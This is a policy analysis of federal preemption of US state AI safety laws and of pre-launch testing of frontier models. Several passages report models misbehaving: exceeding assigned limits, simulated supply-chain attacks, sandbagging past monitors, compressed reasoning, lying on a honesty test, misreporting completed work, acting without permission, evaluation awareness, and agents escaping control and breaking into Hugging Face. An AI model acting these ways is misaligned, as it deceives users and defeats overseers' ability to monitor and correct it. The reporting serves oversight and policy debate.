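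Overriding the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would cancel disclosure duties in all three states and an audit requirement in Illinois. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but allow them to use none. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also makes developers hire independent auditors, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. The audits had not begun when Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, wrote in July.

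### How federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and courts recognise three ways a federal statute can override a state law. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it overrides. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room to regulate it, as the Supreme Court has held for radiation safety at nuclear plants. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

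Field and conflict preemption both require an existing federal statute, and Congress has passed none on testing frontier models, so the campaign has concentrated on express preemption.

An executive order can't substitute for the missing statute. It directs federal officials, and it binds states or companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given them. The president can also have the Justice Department sue a state, or have agencies attach conditions to grants where the law allows it.

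### Two failures in Congress

Some developers openly asked for preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies that voluntarily work with the federal government get relief from state AI rules. This would have replaced enforceable state requirements with voluntary tests.

In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes how the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, instead proposed making federal funding conditional on states not enforcing such laws. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate but have to concern money, so tying the freeze to funding made it more likely to comply with Senate rules. The group opposed both versions and warned that they would leave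 a regulatory vacuum. It was right about the text, which did not require frontier developers to test their models or disclose information under federal law.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists 40 state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of state legislators among the opponents. Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported the freeze. Amodei opposed it in a June New York Times essay and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

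On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on a five-year version days earlier, and many Republicans, including Cruz, voted for removal only after that deal collapsed.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Several Republican governors objected, as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted, and the final bill left preemption out.

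### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

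The FCC route threatened frontier laws most directly, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name, saying it was based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, while the signed order used Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the FCC's involvement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. They have a good argument, since Congress created the FCC to regulate communications and has never given it authority over the safety of AI models.

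In a legislative framework released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. A bill that followed this advice closely would have removed developers' duties under state law and replaced them with few federal ones.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The administration's first court case concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 law required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI raised six constitutional claims and argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment.

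The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) says the department had never before intervened against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Neither claim depends on preemption, so a court that accepted one could strike down a state law without any act of Congress.

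No court has ruled on the claims. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted in late April. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement. The new law centres on transparency and consumer rights and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed version (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

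Neither version of Colorado's law required outside testing of frontier models, so the public lost no safety review when it was repealed. The more worrying lesson for supporters of SB 53 is that a state may weaken a law under pressure before any judge has ruled against it.

Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people has so far remained in effect despite a legal challenge from xAI. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, and the company appealed the same day.

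### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first serious proposal to replace state AI rules with federal ones, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

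In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that went 90 days without meeting a requirement could owe up to $90 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

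Bullock considers the June draft's audit plan much stronger than Illinois's. The Illinois law requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted standards, and the developer pays them. He expects auditors to compete to give clients the least trouble. The June draft would have CAISI license auditors, revoke licences, set minimum requirements for each audit and write rules on conflicts of interest. It would also move CAISI out of NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it.

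Under the draft, the Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for the frameworks developers publish, which California cannot easily do. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

But an auditor who found a developer's precautions inadequate might not be able to get them changed. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear provision requiring the developer to fix what the auditor criticised. The plan also relies on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

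House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

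Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the act would override state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI" but expressly spare others, including child-safety laws. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had said would be very reasonable.

### Anthropic's draft bill

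*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Many safety advocates thought the bill did not meet the standard Anthropic had set in June.

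Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

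Hashim lists several ways this is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

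The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim did find improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. If Illinois or California could license evaluators, a state could fill the largest gap in the federal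 scheme.

Cimino defended the court process by comparing it with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that officials enforcing that law can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. Cimino also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. However, Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency from suspending a model. Congress would need to settle that point, since the government used export controls against Anthropic in June.

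Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable government. That interpretation seems plausible after the June shutdown, but the draft did include a duty to undergo outside evaluation. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

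### Who paid for the campaign

The largest political spender supporting preemption is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Other state legislators could reasonably have taken that as a warning.

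The other side also has industry money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them. Carson helps lead both that group and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

In the March 2026 Democratic primaries in Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. A group linked to Public First supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won renomination in North Carolina. Few voters in these races were choosing a candidate based on preemption, so the results are weak evidence of how much the public supports it.

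Corporate lobbying spending is even harder to attribute to one issue. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each, but those totals also cover subjects such as chip exports, copyright and taxes, and they don't show what each company asked for on state testing laws.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard has become possible. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a chance for light regulation because the administration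 could veto anything stricter.

House bills from November 2026 would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal standard. These bills could only add to the review a developer faces, but they would give Republicans who want a single national rule little reason to support them. Cimino acknowledged this difficulty, saying that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

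If the two parties cannot agree, the states will keep legislating. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent, so a stalemate in Washington may lead to more review than some of the federal bills would.

### What developers would stop owing, and to whom

| Proposal | No longer owed to states | Owed to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific duties, for ten years | Nothing new |
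| December 2025 order | Nothing, unless a court, an agency or the state itself acts | Nothing new |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Duties on model development, including Illinois's audits, for three years | Published frameworks, incident reports and twice-yearly audits by licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties aimed at frontier AI | Assessment of models and practices by licensed evaluators |
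| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Periodic assessment by evaluators who certify themselves |

Neither California nor New York requires developers to pass an external safety review before releasing a model, so critics are wrong when they sometimes describe preemption of those states' laws as removing such a requirement. Illinois comes closer to having one, but its auditors examine how well a company manages risk and follows its own commitments, and a company could release a model between audits.

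The federal proposals have the same weakness. If a developer launched a model at a random point between two audits six months apart, the model would be available for an average of three months before the next audit. Audits can still help before a launch by checking how the company decides whether a model is safe. But to guarantee that an outsider tests every new model before release, Congress would have to require it.

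Preemption could do more damage by blocking future state laws than by overriding existing ones. The House passed its moratorium before SB 53 or the RAISE Act was in force, and the moratorium would have made both unenforceable until 2035. It would also have delayed enforcement of the third-party audits in California's July 2025 draft of SB 53, which were to start in 2030. Bullock makes this argument about the June 2026 draft, whose three-year freeze would have blocked laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as models become more dangerous.

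Preemption could also weaken voluntary testing. If a federal law removed California's power to fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, without replacing it, the state could no longer enforce a developer's promise of outside testing.

### How much do state laws conflict?

Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier safety laws, and the laws are nearly the same. Bullock describes their transparency provisions as "substantially identical", and the June draft copied parts of California's provisions almost word for word. The usual argument for preemption, that companies cannot build one product under fifty sets of rules, is therefore weaker for frontier safety.

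Where the laws differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. A company that reports critical incidents to both California and New York by New York's shorter deadline complies with both laws, and an Illinois audit does not violate any California rule. The extra paperwork costs money, but only large developers have the full duties in California and New York, and they can afford it. Startups have much stronger grounds to complain about state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which vary more and apply to many more companies.

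The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are an odd remedy for a patchwork of state laws, because they would override the laws that differ least and leave in place child-safety laws and others that differ more. The political reason is that few members of Congress want to vote against child-safety laws.

The patchwork argument would be stronger if more states required tests. Suppose five states each required a 30-day evaluation by an evaluator they had licensed. The developer would lose 30 days if the evaluations ran at the same time, but 150 if a shortage of evaluators meant they had to run one after another. States could avoid most of this delay by accepting one another's results. A single federal test would also avoid it, and federal testers could use classified information that state agencies don't have.

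That last advantage is a better reason for federal law than the patchwork of state laws is. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff and experience to run a demanding audit system, and that it needs to start building one before a crisis. This argument supports a strong federal duty, which Congress could create without overriding any state law.

### The wording that would decide

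A few phrases would determine whether a federal law reduced outside review. The first defines how a state law must be connected to AI development to be overridden. A statute that overrides laws "relating to" AI development would cover almost any law that mentions it. One that overrides only a law that "expressly regulates" development would leave laws written in other terms in place. The June draft's "specifically regulating" falls between the two, and no existing preemption statute uses it, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

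Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban was in effect a rule for slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, California could not avoid preemption by banning the sale of untested models instead of requiring developers to test them.

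The draft defined "development" to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, so the ban would have covered a state law requiring outside tests before release. The draft exempted "post-deployment activities", so a state might still have been able to require tests of a model already on sale, but a dangerous result would then come too late to prevent the first harm.

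A floor clause, which lets states go further than the federal minimum, would remove most of this danger. If Congress will not accept one, it could limit the override to duties that the federal law replaces. A federal disclosure rule would then override state disclosure rules, but Illinois could still require audits. The federal law would also need to specify what a developer must do after a bad audit result, and let an agency tighten the standards as models improve.

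The override's starting date could matter as much as any of these. If a three-year override began on the day the president signed the bill, and CAISI took 18 months to write its rules and license auditors, developers would face neither state nor federal audits for half of the override period. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

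## Has competition shortened testing before launch?

Even when a developer accepts outside testing, it can release a model before the testers have learned much. OpenAI gave testers far less time with some of its 2025 models than with GPT-4 two years earlier, and outside testers have often worked on an earlier version than the one released. But the public record does not show test periods getting steadily shorter since then, and in 2026 OpenAI slowed one launch and cancelled another for safety reasons.

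A developer can launch a model without adequate review by giving testers too little time, an outdated version of the model, or too little access to it. It can also publish the system card late, incomplete or not at all, or describe a new model as an update or a preview so that the tests it has promised for new models do not seem to apply.

### Less time

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week before launching the model that May. The Post relied on unnamed employees, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

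Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The allegations concern harm to individual users rather than the catastrophic risks in the Post's story.

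In the best-known report, from April 2025, the Financial Times said that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper had spoken to eight unnamed people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

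METR's public statements support the claim that OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator little time to test its models. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Two months later it said that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software to help the model use tools. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The claim that OpenAI's own staff were also rushed rests on unnamed sources.

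The 2026 figures come mostly from Anthropic's models. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, the same as it had with Mythos 5.1 earlier that September (METR, 2026). That is longer than the week it had with GPT-4.5, but only half the EU code's usual minimum.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Access | Before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Received it one week before launch | Earlier version | Yes |
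| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively short" | Simple tools only | Yes |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research and others | – | Early access for UK AISI | Yes, for UK AISI |
| Anthropic Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | – | API and a little company information | Yes |
| Google 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 | US officials | – | Early access | Yes |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, company data, staff interview | Yes |
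| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | – | – | – |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API | Yes |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before launch | Early version through API, questionnaire, staff interview | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the companies, because METR publishes more about its working conditions than most testers do. It also omits xAI and Meta. xAI signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, and Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies, but the public can't learn from either arrangement how long anyone tested a particular model before launch.

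### An earlier version

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before they release it, so outsiders usually test a checkpoint, a version saved during training. Sometimes the later training changes little. During the dispute over o3, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that it was still bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated.

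An early checkpoint is sometimes much weaker than a later version of the same model. Epoch AI found that the April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners in Project Glasswing, was much stronger on an index of hacking ability than an early checkpoint. An evaluator who saw only the early checkpoint would have badly underestimated the version the partners were about to receive.

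The UK AI Safety Institute and its US counterpart, which later became CAISI, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1 and warned that an updated version might produce different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They also wrote that nobody should read their results as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. News reports and company announcements tend to leave out such warnings, so a reader may learn only that two governments tested the model.

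METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November. Nearly seven weeks is plenty of time to act on a finding, but the longer the gap between testing and launch, the more the model can change.

A developer could reduce this problem by having outsiders test twice. They would do most of their testing on an early version, when they have time to build tasks and fix bugs, and then repeat a few of the most informative tests on the final version. The second round might take only a few days, because the tasks would already work. If the scores barely changed, the earlier results would still be a good guide, but if they rose sharply, the evaluators would have grounds to ask for more time.

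### What testers can see

More testing time helps little if the tester's tasks are too easy. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. In this case, a longer test would have helped only if METR had spent the time writing new tasks, which it can do before it has the model.

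Testing time matters more when a model fails for trivial reasons. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1 models during its access period in 2024, partly because many of the failures looked fixable. A model might be able to finish a task but fail because of a badly formatted command. Until testers fix such problems, they cannot tell whether the failures reflect the limits of the model or of their own software.

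Information from the developer can partly make up for a short test. An evaluator may well learn more in ten days with the benchmark scores and answers that Anthropic gave METR on Mythos 5.1 than in a month with the public chat window. But the evaluator then has to trust the developer's numbers. Anthropic could also edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, although METR did the work unpaid and signed off on the final text.

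METR's reviews also have a narrow purpose. METR used five tasks to test whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It did not try to establish whether the model had hidden goals or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety framework. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards, so a test of how well Mythos does research reveals little about whether Fable's safeguards work.

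OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a wider range of outside tests. UK AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task even when explicitly told the limits, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers. Apollo Research found that it falsified data much less often than its predecessor, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also had outsiders look for jailbreaks. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes.

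These results suggest that outsiders had enough access to find real faults, but OpenAI itself decided how many were acceptable in a model it was selling.

UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, after the White House had asked American developers to hold models back. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern inside the British government. The case is poor evidence that competition has shortened testing, because the White House request explains it better.

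### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can check publication dates without relying on anonymous sources, so the evidence on late system cards is firmer. Three cases from 2025 attracted the most criticism:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first model card about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the company replied that it was meeting its commitments.
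- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and would not get one.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

A company may have run the tests even if it has not published a card. For six weeks, the adviser's statement was the only public assurance about Grok 4, and nobody outside the company could examine the methods or scores behind it. A late card is also less useful to customers, who may have already built products on the model by the time they learn of its faults.

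Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. At the launch in November 2025, it said it had given UK AISI early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other private firms.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers to disclose certain information, so omitting it may break the law. Complaints have shifted since then towards what developers leave out of their system cards. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

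A larger dispute concerns the risk of losing control of a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards had a section corresponding to any of the four dangers.

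OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This answer is reasonable for hacking, which the older policy covers, but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says that policy does not assess. The answer on loss of control is weaker still because two of the releases came around the time that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the third came weeks later.

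The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares companies more broadly, with reviewers grading them on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including xAI and Meta, were in the D range. The index rewards disclosure, so it is a better guide to openness than to the quality of the tests. This edition also predates the 2026 launches in the table.

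### New models called updates

Companies usually promise to test new models more thoroughly than updates, which gives them a reason to call a new model an update. The clearest disputed case is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer before answering. A new version, which Google released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

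Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had also run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

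A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing and the size of the jump in score make this plausible, but a model can also score much higher on a reasoning test when it has more time to think. Either way, the score was high enough that Google should have published new results with Deep Think.

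The label also mattered in two other cases. OpenAI did not publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier one. xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A coding agent that misreports what it has done can cause serious damage, so this exemption makes little sense.

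None of this proves that the companies chose the labels to avoid testing. A rule based on measured ability could make their motive less important. If an updated model scored well above the last tested version on an agreed set of benchmarks, the developer would have to test it as a new model, whatever its label.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026 and treated as its first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had launched without them, and had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

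*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for a long time. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

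OpenAI weakened this defence by also saying that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode was among those who said the framework did not look ambiguous to them.

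OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model, so nobody outside the company could dispute that reading before the launch. An auditor with access to the draft could have questioned it earlier, and OpenAI could then have added the safeguards or changed the rule openly.

California has not announced any finding on the complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state did open an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

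In November, California sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations, which concern unsafe internal testing more than short testing before a launch.

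### What more time buys

Testers who look for rare failures need many attempts. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of tasks. The chance that it behaves well in all of n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

If this chance is below 5 per cent, testers who see no failures can rule out that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. Solving for p gives a simple approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three:

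highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would still fail 100 times a day if customers gave it a million such tasks daily.

How long testing takes depends on how many trials the testers can run at once. If each trial lasts two hours and they can run 50 at a time, 300 trials take 12 hours and 30,000 take 50 days. With 500 at a time, the larger test takes five days. A developer could therefore help outside testers as much by raising their usage limits as by delaying the launch.

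OpenAI's defence of shorter testing has some merit because an automated system can run thousands of trials overnight and flag the suspicious ones, which would have taken human testers months. Short tests also add up. A company that tests four models for two weeks each over five months does eight weeks of testing in total. If each model is only a small advance on the last, testers can reuse most of their tasks and focus on what has changed.

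But automation does not speed up everything. The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and 30,000 variations on one question could all miss the same fault. People still have to think of new ways a model might cause harm. The Financial Times reported that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, and a one-week test is likely to miss such capabilities.

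Automated monitors can also lose evidence as models change. Futurum Group notes that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and more compressed reasoning than its predecessor, which gives monitors less to examine. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform undetected by monitors built to catch this. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens even long tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

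### Launches that OpenAI slowed or stopped

Companies sometimes cancel a finished model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

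Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also acted without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had shelved the model.

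OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after the model reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web (2026). The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that improving the security of its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Before staff could use such models internally, OpenAI also began to require an alignment evaluation, which could block that use.

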